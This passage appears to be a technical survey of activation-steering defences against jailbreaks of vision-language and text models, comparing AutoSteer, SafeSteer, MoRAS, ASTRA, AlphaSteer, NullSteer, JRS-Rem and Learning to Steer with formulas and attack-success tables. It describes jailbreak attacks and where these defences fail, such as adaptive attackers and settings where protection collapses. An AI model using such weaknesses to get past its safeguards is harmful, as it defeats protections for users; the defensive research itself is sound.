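*Automating Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoSteer, a system for models that take images. AutoSteer chooses a layer of the model, trains a risk probe on it and uses the probe's score to switch on a separate refusal component.

To choose the layer, the group wrote pairs of similar sentences in which one sentence was safe and the other toxic. At each layer, they subtracted the safe sentence's hidden state from the toxic one's. They then measured how well these differences agreed across pairs:

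$$\text{SAS}(l) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos\left(\delta_l^{(i)},\ \delta_l^{(j)}\right)$$

Here $\delta_l^{(i)}$ is the difference for pair $i$ at layer $l$, and $N$ is the number of pairs. If the differences for three pairs have cosine similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 with each other, the layer's score is 0.7. A high score means the change from safe to toxic moves the hidden state in a similar direction whatever the sentence is about. AutoSteer uses the layer with the highest score.

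The probe is a small neural network with 64 hidden units. Wu and colleagues trained it on 3,000 toxic inputs from VLSafe, a set of harmful requests about images, and 3,000 safe ones. It outputs a risk score $s$ between 0 and 1. The system normally switches on the refusal component when $s$ reaches 0.5:

$$e_v' = \left(I + \epsilon\,\alpha(s)\,W\right)e_v, \qquad \alpha(s) = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s<0.5\\ 1 & \text{if } s\ge 0.5\end{cases}$$

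The model compares the vector $e_v$ for each vocabulary entry $v$ with the final hidden state to compute how likely that entry is to come next. AutoSteer changes these vectors and leaves the hidden states unchanged. The matrix $W$, trained on toxic examples, makes the words of a refusal more likely, and the constant $\epsilon$ sets the strength of this change.

Wu and colleagues also measured what happened when they steered every input. This makes it possible to rearrange the error formula and estimate how many attacks the probe caught:

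$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{unsteered}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{remaining}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{unsteered}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{steered}}}$$

The table applies this to two tests with harmful text. The last column is an estimate, again assuming that missed and caught attacks are equally dangerous.

| Model and test | ASR, no defence | ASR, every input steered | ASR, AutoSteer | Estimated TPR |
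|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, VLSafe | 60.0% | 2.0% | 4.2% | 96% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, ToViLaG+ | 44.8% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 92% |
| Chameleon, VLSafe | 67.8% | 15.4% | 15.4% | 100% |
| Chameleon, ToViLaG+ | 51.6% | 17.2% | 18.8% | 95% |

On LLaVA-OneVision, the probe had missed most of the attacks that still succeeded, so a better probe would help most. On Chameleon, the probe caught nearly every attack, and the refusal component was the weak part. The probe's training data also came from VLSafe, so its TPR on VLSafe is probably higher than it would be on new attacks. Attacks that put the harmful content in the image can be much harder to stop. In tests by Park and colleagues on LLaVA-1.5, AutoSteer reduced FigStep's success rate only from 59.3% to 55.0%.

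Wu and colleagues used the probe's score, which ranges from 0 to 1, only to switch steering on or off. Scaling the steering strength with the score would not have helped much, because in their results the scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1 and did not measure how harmful a request was. For example, one request that led to an unsafe answer scored 0.0007.

Stronger steering was not always safer. As the strength was gradually increased for a request about stealing skis, the model at first gave more detailed suggestions. At higher strengths it drifted off topic or refused, and it could then return to unsafe answers. Chameleon's output also began to break down into repeated warnings when $\epsilon$ exceeded about 0.15. An operator who scales the strength should therefore test intermediate settings as well as the maximum.

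### SafeSteer: a safety prefix turned into a vector

*SafeSteer* (Zeng, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a method for vision-language models, scales the steering strength continuously and computes a new steering vector for every request. An unrelated text-only method, also called *SafeSteer* (2025), steers towards safe content suited to the category of the request.

The system runs each request through the model with and without a safety prefix, a short text that begins "As an AI assistant". The raw steering vector is the difference between the hidden states at one layer:

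$$v_{\text{raw}} = a(I,\ T\oplus s) - a(I,\ T)$$

Here $I$ is the image, $T$ is the text and $s$ is the prefix. The difference shows how the prefix changes the model's processing of this request.

Some of that change has nothing to do with safety, so Zeng and colleagues clean the vector. In advance, they collect raw vectors for many malicious and benign inputs and stack them into a matrix. Singular value decomposition finds the directions that account for most of the variation among these vectors. The group keeps the top few (five worked best on LLaVA-1.5) as the columns of a matrix $B$ and calls the space they span the safety subspace. For a new request, the system splits the raw vector into the part inside this subspace and the rest, then strengthens the first and weakens the second:

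$$v_{\text{proj}} = BB^{T}v_{\text{raw}}, \qquad v_{\text{final}} = \gamma_{\text{amp}}\,v_{\text{proj}} + \gamma_{\text{sup}}\,(v_{\text{raw}} - v_{\text{proj}})$$

In an invented example, the subspace is the first axis and the raw vector is (3, 1, 2). The part inside the subspace is (3, 0, 0) and the rest is (0, 1, 2). Multiplying these by 1.5 and 0.5 and adding the results gives the cleaned vector (4.5, 0.5, 1), which points much closer to the first axis. The method assumes that the largest shared effects of the prefix concern safety, but they could also include effects on tone or length, which the decomposition cannot separate from effects on safety.

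A small neural network reads the last input token's hidden states from the last few layers and estimates the probability $p$ that the request is malicious. This sets the steering coefficient:

$$\alpha = \alpha_{\text{init}}\,(2p-1), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{v_{\text{final}}}{\|v_{\text{final}}\|}\,\|h\|$$

Zeng and colleagues set $\alpha_{\text{init}}$ = 1 for LLaVA-1.5, so for a request with $p$ = 1, the steering vector has the same magnitude as the hidden state. The system applies this vector while the model generates the first 30 tokens. If $\alpha$ is positive, the system also puts the safety prefix at the start of the response.

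If $p$ is below 0.5, the coefficient is negative and the system steers in the opposite direction. Zeng and colleagues do this to make answers to benign requests more informative. But suppose the classifier misses an attack and gives it a $p$ of 0.1. Then

$$\alpha = 1\times(2\times 0.1 - 1) = -0.8,$$

and the system pushes the model away from safety at 0.8 of full strength. In the error formula, the ASR for missed attacks could then be higher than the ASR of the undefended model. If it rose from 60% to 75% in the earlier example, the remaining ASR would be 8.5% instead of 7.75%. An operator could avoid this by setting $\alpha$ to zero whenever $p$ is below 0.5, perhaps at some cost in the quality of ordinary answers.

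The group tested the method with 40 harmful requests in eight forms, one with a blank image and the others modified by seven attacks. On LLaVA-1.5, the average ASR fell from 62.8% to 5.9%:

| Form of the request | Successes without defence (of 40) | Successes with SafeSteer (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image | 18 | 3 |
| FigStep | 39 | 2 |
| Query-relevant images | 37 | 1 |
| SI-Attack | 13 | 0 |
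| VAJM | 20 | 5 |
| BAP | 16 | 1 |
| UMK | 35 | 4 |
| HADES | 23 | 3 |

The average ASR also fell from 25.6% to 1.8% on MiniGPT-4 and from 24.4% to 3.7% on Qwen2.5-VL. The results for individual attacks are imprecise because each attack has only 40 samples. Zero successes in 40 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 7.5%, and five successes with a rate between about 4% and 27%. The 320 samples also provide less information than 320 different requests would, because every attack uses the same 40 requests, all about illegal activities. In a second test, with 450 inputs covering five kinds of harm, the ASR on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 57.3% to 5.1%.

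Zeng and colleagues also added the components one at a time, scoring ordinary ability with MM-Vet, the collection of questions about pictures:

| Defence on LLaVA-1.5 | Average ASR | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 28.1 |
| Safety prefix on every request | 21.2% | 9.2 |
| Safety prefix on flagged requests | 21.2% | 27.8 |
| With raw steering vector | 13.4% | 28.0 |
| With cleaned steering vector | 10.9% | 29.7 |
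| With scaled strength (full SafeSteer) | 5.9% | 29.8 |

The written prefix alone accounts for almost three quarters of the fall in ASR. Adding steering cut the number of successful attacks further, from 68 to 19. Cleaning the vector accounts for only eight of those 49 prevented attacks, although it also raised the MM-Vet score.

The second and third rows show how much the gate matters. A fall from 28.1 to 27.8 corresponds to an FPR of about 1.6% by the formula for benign requests. Making the prefix conditional did not change the ASR, so the classifier must have caught nearly every attack that the prefix could stop.

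The classifier's AUROC was at least 0.993 on every model, but the conditions were favourable because the benign inputs were again MM-Vet questions, which look very different from attacks. If the classifier flagged 20% of shopkeepers' questions about shoplifting, and the prefix harmed the answers to them as much as it harmed answers to MM-Vet questions, the loss would be more than ten times as large.

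SafeSteer took 2.05 seconds per MM-Vet answer on LLaVA-1.5, compared with 1.71 seconds for the undefended model. On harmful requests it was faster, taking 2.42 seconds compared with 4.26, probably because refusals are short.

### MoRAS: finding the risk in the image

A detector that reads hidden states can use only the information that has reached them. Park and colleagues argue that models often attend too little to the dangerous part of an image. Their method, Multimodal Risk-Adaptive Steering (MoRAS), is designed to correct this before measuring the risk.

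They paired the question "How can I make the item in the image?" with photographs of safe objects, such as chairs and clothes, and of dangerous ones, such as firearms. In LLaVA-1.5, the text tokens gave little attention to the objects. The group then measured how well the last token's hidden states separated the two sets, using the Fisher discriminant ratio:

$$\text{FDR} = (\mu_s-\mu_u)^{T}\,(\Sigma_s+\Sigma_u+\epsilon I)^{-1}\,(\mu_s-\mu_u)$$

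Here $\mu_s$ and $\mu_u$ are the average states for safe and unsafe inputs, $\Sigma_s$ and $\Sigma_u$ describe how widely each set is spread, and $\epsilon I$ is a small term that keeps the calculation stable. When each state is a single number and both variances are 1, averages 2 apart give a ratio of 4/2 = 2, and averages 1 apart give 0.5.

The ratio was low for the original question. Adding a safety instruction did not raise it, and the model's attention to the object stayed weak. Adding a short written summary of the image raised both, and the safety instruction then raised the ratio further. Removing the image but keeping the summary lowered the ratio, so the summary could not replace the image.

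This is good evidence that the summary helps, but weaker evidence that it helps by increasing attention to the dangerous object. The summary also names the object in text, where the model's refusal training is most effective. Separating the two explanations would require increasing attention to the object without naming it.

MoRAS uses the summary in three stages. First, the model briefly describes the image, and the system adds this description and a safety instruction to the user's question.

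Second, the model generates the first three tokens of an answer to the expanded question. The system compares its probabilities for these tokens with those from typical refusals, which it gets by averaging the hidden states from 50 unsafe text requests. The similarity $S$ gives most weight to the first token and is high if the answer is starting out like a refusal. A sigmoid function turns it into a risk score:

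$$r(S) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(S-S_b)}}$$

The baseline $S_b$ is the average similarity for 100 calibration inputs, and $k$ sets how sharply the risk score rises with similarity. With an invented baseline of 0.4 and $k$ = 10, a similarity of 0.1 gives a risk score of about 0.05, 0.4 gives 0.5, and 0.8 gives 0.98.

Third, the system discards those tokens and answers the original question, without the summary or the safety instruction. For each of the first three output tokens, it moves the final layer's hidden state towards the average refusal state $\mu_p$ for that position:

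$$h' = h + r(S)\,(\mu_p - h)$$

A score of 0 leaves the state unchanged, and a score of 1 replaces it with the average refusal state. The steering cannot overshoot that state or push the model away from refusal. The methods therefore respond very differently to a low score. The table shows steering strength as a share of each method's maximum, with negative values for steering away from safety. The three detectors differ, so the same score does not indicate the same risk.

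| Score | AutoSteer | SafeSteer | MoRAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

MoRAS changes only the final layer, so it can influence the rest of the answer only through the first three tokens, for instance by making the answer begin with "I'm sorry". When the score is near 1, this is much like writing the start of a refusal for the model and letting it continue. That is often enough to make the model refuse, but it might apologise and then answer anyway.

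Park and colleagues tested the first stage alone, with the model answering the expanded question directly, and then the full method. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Defence | ASR on SPA-VL | ASR on FigStep | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 59.3% | 30.5 |
| Expanded question only | 7.1% | 2.8% | 28.6 |
| All three stages | 7.6% | 2.8% | 30.5 |

SPA-VL covers many kinds of harmful requests about images. On both sets of attacks, the summary and the safety instruction account for the entire drop in ASR. The risk score and the steering restore the original MM-Vet score by keeping the safety instruction away from the final answer.

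Text therefore provides most of the protection in SafeSteer and all of it in this test of MoRAS. An operator without access to hidden states could use a separate detector to decide when to add a written safety instruction and a summary of the image. In SafeSteer, adding a prefix only to flagged requests cut the ASR by about two thirds and hardly affected the MM-Vet score. Operators who can steer should compare their system with this simpler defence, using the same detector for both, to measure how much steering adds.

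## Steering methods that decide from the activation itself

Gated steering needs a separate detector, but some steering methods do not. They use one formula both to change the hidden state and to set the size of the change, which is meant to be close to zero on benign inputs. This leaves one less component to maintain, but the formula still has to distinguish benign inputs from malicious ones. Like a detector, it can miss a malicious input or treat a benign one as malicious.

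### ASTRA: subtracting a harmful direction

*Steering Away from Harm* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2024) presents ASTRA, which subtracts a direction associated with harmful answers from a vision-language model's hidden state. The researchers built this direction from 16 photographs whose pixels they had altered to make the model comply with harmful requests.

Some parts of an altered image contribute much more to the attack than others. To find them, the group masked random sets of visual tokens and recorded how likely the model was to begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure". After 96 such trials, they fitted a linear model:

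$$\log P(\text{“Sure, …”}) \approx w_0 + \sum_i w_i\,g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is 1 if visual token $i$ is visible and 0 if it is masked. A large weight $w_i$ means token $i$ makes compliance more likely. The group used Lasso, a kind of regression that sets most weights to zero, which helps when there are more visual tokens than trials.

They then masked the 15 tokens with the largest weights and compared the last token's hidden state with and without the mask. They left the user's message empty in both cases so that the result would not depend on a particular request. The steering vector $v$ is the average of this difference over the 16 images.

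While the model generates its answer, ASTRA changes the hidden state of each new token at one layer:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\max\left(\frac{(h-h_0)\cdot v}{\|h-h_0\|\,\|v\|},\ 0\right)\|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity between $v$ and the hidden state minus an average activation $h_0$. ASTRA subtracts more of $v$ when the similarity is higher, and leaves the state unchanged when it is zero or negative.

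Subtracting $h_0$ matters because hidden states tend to cluster around a point far from the origin. Measured from the origin, they all lie in roughly the same direction. Suppose that $v$ is (1, 0), the average is (10, 10), a benign state is (9, 11) and an adversarial one is (12, 10.5):

| State | Cosine with $v$ before centring | State minus average | Cosine with $v$ after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
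| Benign (9, 11) | 0.63 | (−1, 1) | −0.71 |
| Adversarial (12, 10.5) | 0.75 | (2, 0.5) | 0.97 |

Without centring, steering in proportion to the cosine would affect the benign state 84% as strongly as the adversarial one. With centring, steering leaves the benign state unchanged and, if $\alpha$ is 0.1, moves the adversarial state to about (10.5, 10.5), close to the average.

Wang and colleagues calculated $h_0$ from only 21 ordinary photographs, each with the question "What is the image about?" Centring still cut the attack success rate on Qwen2-VL from 50.0% to 6.1%, with pixel changes of up to 16/255. Choosing the right tokens mattered about as much, since the rate was 46.8% with a vector built from whole images.

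### ASTRA's results

The main test paired 110 harmful requests with altered images. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, with JailGuard for comparison:

| Limit on pixel changes | MiniGPT-4, no defence | JailGuard | ASTRA | Qwen2-VL, no defence | JailGuard | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 44.6 | 30.0 | 9.1 | 67.3 | 19.1 | 6.1 |
| 32/255 | 47.3 | 32.7 | 13.2 | 70.5 | 20.0 | 5.0 |
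| 64/255 | 49.1 | 27.3 | 15.5 | 71.8 | 21.8 | 18.2 |
| No limit | 53.6 | 28.2 | 9.1 | 76.4 | 15.5 | 15.5 |

ASTRA did at least as well as JailGuard in every row and added less than a millisecond per output token, whereas JailGuard has to generate answers to several altered copies of the input. On MiniGPT-4, 24.6% of the requests succeeded even with an unaltered photograph. ASTRA's rates are lower, so the direction probably captures something about harmful answers as well as altered pixels.

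ASTRA moves the state away from harmful answers but not towards a refusal, so a steered model can answer a different question instead of refusing. When Wang and colleagues asked a steered LLaVA-1.5 for a plan to manipulate stock prices, it described the lizard in the attached photograph. Such an answer is acceptable when the user is an attacker, but a user whose harmless request triggers strong steering could also get an irrelevant answer and no explanation.

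The group also took a vector built from slightly altered images and tested it on other kinds of attack:

| Attack | MiniGPT-4, no defence | With ASTRA | Qwen2-VL, no defence | With ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated picture of the harmful subject | 13.8% | 3.8% | 20.0% | 11.3% |
| Harmful phrase written in the image | 43.8% | 11.3% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Picture and phrase together | 43.3% | 8.8% | 61.3% | 40.0% |
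| Altered pixels, unfamiliar kinds of picture | 70.9% | 5.5% | 74.6% | 21.8% |
| Text with an optimised suffix | 58.2% | 9.1% | 81.8% | 30.9% |

ASTRA's steering vector transferred well on MiniGPT-4. On Qwen2-VL, it did little against harmful phrases written in the image. Each of the first three tests had 80 inputs, so ASTRA stopped about four of the 31 attacks that had succeeded without it.

Attackers who knew the model's weights, the steering vector and its strength did much better. When they optimised images against the defended model, 14% to 25% of attacks succeeded on MiniGPT-4 and 30% to 35% on LLaVA-1.5. Little protection remained on Qwen2-VL, where 58% to 69% succeeded, compared with 67% to 76% on the undefended model. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe the protection as robust in most cases. An operator should at least keep the vector and its strength secret.

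Scores on benign inputs changed little. The MM-Vet score went from 19.4 to 20.6 on MiniGPT-4, from 49.1 to 48.7 on Qwen2-VL and from 32.6 to 30.6 on LLaVA-1.5. The test had only 100 questions, so changes of this size could be due to chance. Scores on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, moved by less than one point, and no model answered fewer of the XSTest prompts that sound alarming but are harmless.

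These tests do not cover every input an operator might receive. The formula steers whenever the centred cosine is above zero, and the centre is an average over everyday photographs paired with one simple question. Medical scans or screenshots of code may lie in a different direction from that centre, and some could have a positive cosine for reasons unrelated to harm. Including such inputs in the average would be an easy precaution.

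### AlphaSteer: using directions that benign inputs do not use

ASTRA relies on benign states falling on the right side of a single direction. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, developed a method for text models that uses many directions at once and makes the change vanish on a whole sample of benign prompts. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $\Delta$ and adds the result:

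$$h' = h + \lambda\,\Delta h$$

The matrix should make $\Delta h$ zero for a benign state and close to a refusal vector $r$ for a malicious state, where $r$ is calculated in the same way as ALTSTEER's.

Both conditions can hold if malicious states use directions that benign ones do not. Suppose a hidden state has three numbers, the sampled benign states are (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0), and a malicious state is (2, 1, 2). The benign states never use the third number. If the refusal vector is (−1, 1, 0), this matrix works:

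$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\\2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first two columns are zero, so the first two numbers of a state have no effect on the result. Any benign state whose third number is zero stays unchanged, including states outside the sample, such as (5, −4, 0).

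The directions that the benign states do not use form what mathematicians call the null space. To find it, Sheng and colleagues put the benign states side by side as the columns of a matrix $H_b$ and calculate the eigenvectors of $H_b H_b^T$. Each eigenvector is a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how much the benign states use that direction. With the unused directions as the columns of a matrix $U$, the projection

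$$P = UU^T$$

keeps the part of a state that lies in the null space and removes the rest. In the example, $P$ would turn (2, 1, 2) into (0, 0, 2). The method then sets $\Delta = MP$. For a sampled benign state, $Ph = 0$, so $\Delta h = M \cdot 0 = 0$ whatever $M$ contains. This leaves the developer free to choose $M$ using malicious states alone, by minimising

$$\|MPH_m - R\|^2 + c\,\|MP\|^2$$

where the columns of $H_m$ are malicious states and every column of $R$ is the refusal vector. The second term keeps the matrix small. The problem has an exact solution,

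$$M = R\,H_m^T P^T\left(P H_m H_m^T P^T + c\,PP^T\right)^{+},$$

where $^+$ marks the pseudoinverse, a version of the matrix inverse that exists for every matrix. The whole calculation took 90 seconds for Llama 3.1, compared with 20 minutes to train the model to refuse using the same amount of data.

Real benign states have at least a small component in every direction, so an exact null space would be empty or nearly empty. Sheng and colleagues instead treat the 60% of directions with the smallest eigenvalues as unused, which is about 2,460 of 4,096 directions in Llama 3.1. The change on benign inputs is therefore small but not exactly zero.

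The training data contained about 14,000 benign prompts and 2,000 malicious ones, and included none of the seven types of jailbreak used in the test. The benign score below is the average of four tests: harmless prompts from XSTest, general instructions and two sets of maths problems.

| Model | Attacks refused, no defence | Refusal vector on every prompt | AlphaSteer | Benign score, no defence | Refusal vector on every prompt | AlphaSteer |
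|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 100.0% | 91.9% | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6% | 100.0% | 97.3% | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.7% | 99.4% | 98.2% | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

AlphaSteer kept most of the protection of constant steering and lost at most 1.7 points on benign tasks. Its weakest result was on Llama, where it refused 63% of requests written in a cipher. In a separate test, an attacker who could see the defence spent 200 steps optimising prompts against it. The model refused 95.5% of these prompts, compared with 57.5% without AlphaSteer, though a more persistent attacker might do better.

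Protection can depend heavily on the strength $\lambda$. Under one attack that scrambles the characters of a request, Llama refused 2% of prompts at a strength of 0.4, 49% at 0.45 and 99% at 0.5, the default. An operator who lowers the strength slightly to limit its effect on benign users could lose almost all protection against some attacks.

### Benign inputs outside the sample

The guarantee covers only directions that the benign sample uses. Suppose a new benign state in the example is (1, 2, 1). It has a third number that no sampled benign state had, so

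$$\Delta\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\0.5\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

which is half of the refusal vector. The formula treats the new input as half malicious, though the only thing wrong with it is that it is new. This is the problem that benign-only detectors have with medical images, except that the system now changes the answer instead of raising an alarm.

Sheng and colleagues measure the risk with a coverage score. It is the share of a benign state $b$'s squared length that lies in the directions the sample uses:

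$$\text{coverage}(b) = \frac{\|P_k b\|^2}{\|b\|^2}$$

Here $P_k$ projects onto the $k$ directions that the sample uses most. For (1, 2, 1), the coverage is 5/6, or 0.83. Coverage uses squared lengths, so high scores can be slightly misleading. At a coverage of 0.96, the part outside the sampled directions still has a fifth of the state's length. Whether that part causes a refusal depends on how much it resembles the malicious training states.

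In one test, the group removed all the maths problems from the benign sample and then tested the models on maths. Average coverage on Llama fell only from 0.97 to 0.92, and its maths scores did not fall. Qwen2.5 had the largest loss, at four points. Other prompts evidently use most of the same directions as maths problems.

Shrinking the whole sample from 14,000 benign prompts to 3,000 did more damage, lowering Llama's average benign score from 67.3 to 52.9. The model did not get worse at refusing attacks, so an operator who watched only the attack success rate would not notice the problem.

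The share of directions treated as unused also matters. Raising it gives the matrix more room to recognise attacks but protects fewer benign directions:

| Directions treated as unused | Attacks refused on Llama 3.1 | Benign score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.8% | 67.4 |
| 30% | 92.4% | 67.3 |
| 60% | 91.9% | 67.3 |
| 90% | 97.9% | 63.4 |
| 99% | 98.8% | 42.1 |

Since 30% worked as well as 60% here, the lower value seems the better starting point for a service with varied users. An operator can also calculate coverage on local benign traffic before switching the system on, which requires no attack data or labelled answers. Groups of requests with unusually low coverage should be added to the benign sample.

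### NullSteer: the same idea for images

Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, apply this approach to VLMs and call it NullSteer. They collect benign states from image-text pairs, calculate the projection in the same way and fit the matrix to states from altered images. They used ASTRA's models and test design, so the two methods are easy to compare. The attack success rates below are averages over the four limits on pixel changes:

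| Model | ASR, no defence | ASTRA | NullSteer | MM-Vet, no defence | ASTRA | NullSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 48.6% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 19.4 | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 71.5% | 11.2% | 9.5% | 49.1 | 48.7 | 49.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 54.3% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 32.6 | 30.6 | 31.2 |

NullSteer came out ahead on every model, but only by about two points, or roughly two of the 110 requests. It also shares ASTRA's main weakness, since 32.5% of attacks with a harmful phrase written in the image still succeeded on Qwen2-VL, compared with 33.8% under ASTRA. Zhu and colleagues report that against attackers who knew the defence, NullSteer cut the success rate on MiniGPT-4 from 49.1% to 19.3% at a limit of 64/255. A test on Qwen2-VL would have been more informative, because MiniGPT-4 is the model on which ASTRA held up best.

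The null space probably doesn't explain NullSteer's good benign scores. NullSteer reports that these scores stopped improving at about eight benign activations, whereas AlphaSteer needed thousands of prompts. If this means eight individual activations, they span at most eight of several thousand directions, and the formula protects almost nothing outside them. The scores may instead be good because the everyday questions in MM-Vet have little in common with the altered images that NullSteer learned from. In that case, NullSteer would lose more performance on harder benign inputs.

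The published formula also needs care. Besides the refusal target, it has a term based on harmful directions $V$, which the group found by masking image tokens as in ASTRA:

$$\beta\,\|MPH_m - V\|^2$$

Zhu and colleagues describe this term as suppressing harmful directions, but minimising it makes the added change resemble $V$, which would push the state further in the harmful direction. The sign may be a misprint, so anyone who builds the method from the paper should test both signs.

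### Removing the shift that an image causes

Wei and colleagues compare the model's internal state for a request with its state for the same request without the image. On LLaVA-1.5, adding even a blank image to harmful prompts raised their success rate by 28 percentage points.

They first calculate a jailbreak direction $d$ from 50 harmful requests that the model answered and 50 that it refused. It points from the average refused state to the average answered state and has length 1. For a new input, they measure how far the image moved the state along this direction:

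$$s = \left(h_{\text{image + text}} - h_{\text{text}}\right)\cdot d$$

This number is the jailbreak-related shift. If it makes up a large enough part of the total shift, the defence, called JRS-Rem, removes it:

$$h' = h_{\text{image + text}} - s\,d \qquad \text{if} \qquad \frac{s}{\|h_{\text{image + text}} - h_{\text{text}}\|} > 0.2$$

Suppose the text alone gives the state (1, 2), the image changes it to (4, 6), and $d$ is (1, 0). The total shift is (3, 4), which has length 5, and $s$ is 3. The ratio is 0.6, so JRS-Rem changes the state to (1, 6). This removes the movement towards a jailbreak and keeps the rest of the image's effect.

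The method has a threshold, but the same value worked for all the models in the main tests. The ratio was typically above 0.3 for successful jailbreaks and below 0.1 for benign inputs. JRS-Rem corrects only the last input token, before the answer begins. It needs two extra passes over the input, which slightly delay the first word but do not slow the rest of the answer.

The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B cover three situations:

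| Attack | ASR, no defence | With JRS-Rem |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text with a related picture and phrase, HADES | 84.9% | 12.4% |
| The same, MM-SafetyBench | 81.4% | 11.7% |
| The same, RedTeam2K | 49.8% | 21.9% |
| Harm only in the image, HADES | 67.0% | 35.3% |
| Harm only in the image, MM-SafetyBench | 67.2% | 19.1% |
| Altered pixels, HADES | 76.1% | 11.3% |
| Shuffled text and image, SI-Attack | 85.2% | 14.9% |

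The MM-Vet score fell from 32.1 to 31.6, and scores on two other benign tests did not change at all.

A further experiment suggests that the direction helps cause jailbreaks. When Wei and colleagues pushed the states of refused requests along it, LLaVA answered between 68% and 80% of those requests. The direction was also fairly stable, with cosine similarities above 0.7 between every pair of versions calculated from three datasets and three types of image.

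JRS-Rem let the most attacks through on HADES when only the image was harmful. This makes sense because the method uses the text-only state as its reference. When the text is harmless by itself, undoing the image's effect on refusal gives the model little reason to refuse. This doesn't fully explain the result, since the method still halved the success rate of these attacks on LLaVA and cut it to 3.6% on InternVL, a larger model. JRS-Rem offers no protection against text-only jailbreaks because they contain no image whose effect it could undo.

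Conversely, JRS-Rem could cause over-refusal when an image shows that an alarming message is harmless. If the message "Shoot!" comes with a picture of a basketball game, the picture should shift the model's activations away from refusal, and JRS-Rem might remove that shift. The benign tests contained mostly ordinary questions, which sound harmless even without their images. A better test would use messages that sound alarming until the model sees the image.

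### Learning to Steer: a different vector for each input

ASTRA and JRS-Rem vary how far they move the state but always move it along the same line, even though different requests need different responses. The model should decline to explain how to break into a bank account, but if someone photographs a rash and asks which medicine to take, it should give general information and suggest seeing a doctor.

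Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer*, train a small network to predict a suitable vector for each input. To create the training targets, they add two alternative endings to each request. For a harmful request, one ending treats the activity as harmful and the other treats it as safe. For a medical, legal or financial question, one ending refers the user to a professional and the other leaves the matter to the AI. The target is the difference between the two hidden states at one layer:

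$$z_X = h(X^{+}) - h(X^{-})$$

Here $X^{+}$ is the request with the desired ending and $X^{-}$ is the request with the undesired one.

These endings are not available when a real user sends a request, because someone would first have to decide which pair fits. The network $g$ therefore learns to predict $z_X$ from the original request's last token. It has one hidden layer of 100 units, and its training minimises the squared error $\|z_X - g(h_X)\|^2$. During use, the system adds the prediction to the state of every output token:

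$$h' = h + \alpha\,g(h_X)$$

For safety, the network takes its input from layer 30 of LLaVA-1.5, and the system steers layer 15. A later layer can guide the steering of an earlier one because the model finishes processing the request before it generates the answer. Unlike SafeSteer, which also computes a vector for each request, the method needs no extra pass over the input.

The test used MM-SafetyBench images that contain a generated picture and a written phrase. The unsafe score is the share of answers that a guard model rated unsafe, averaged over thresholds of 0.5 and above. For medical, legal and financial questions, the referral score is the share of answers that mention consulting a professional. Another model rated answer quality from 0 to 9.

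| Steering | Unsafe score | Referral score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.276 | 0.250 | 6.92 |
| Random vector of similar size | 0.183 | 0.224 | 6.36 |
| Average vector, refusal endings only | 0.089 | 0.276 | 6.42 |
| Average vector, both kinds of ending | 0.161 | 0.329 | 6.61 |
| Predicted vector (Learning to Steer) | 0.082 | 0.395 | 6.56 |

An average vector has to compromise between safety and referrals. The version built from refusal endings nearly matched the predicted vector on safety but seldom produced a referral, and mixing in the other endings improved referrals but reduced safety. The predicted vector did best on both. The random vector achieved almost half of the fall in the unsafe score, probably by disrupting the answers, so a lower unsafe score is not in itself evidence that a steering vector represents safety.

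The improvement in referrals is promising but small in absolute terms. The scores are consistent with a test of 76 such questions, which would mean 30 referrals with the predicted vector, 25 with the mixed average and 19 without steering. Parekh and colleagues counted referrals by searching for set phrases, and this method does not check whether the rest of the answer was sound. The training and test questions also came from the same dataset and twelve categories.

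Unlike the other methods here, Learning to Steer has nothing in its formula that makes the change small for benign inputs. The network predicts a vector for every request, and every request in the safety test was harmful or sensitive, so the system's effect on ordinary questions is unknown. A developer could add ordinary questions to the training data with a target of zero. Alternatively, they could multiply the hidden state by a null-space projection before passing it to the network and remove the network's constant terms. A state with no component outside the benign directions would then produce no steering.

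## Measuring the effect on benign tasks

A defence can harm ordinary users by making the model get more answers wrong, refuse harmless requests, write worse answers or take longer to reply. One of these effects can be large while the others are close to zero, so a developer has to measure each of them by running the same benign requests with and without the defence.

### Accuracy, answer quality and speed

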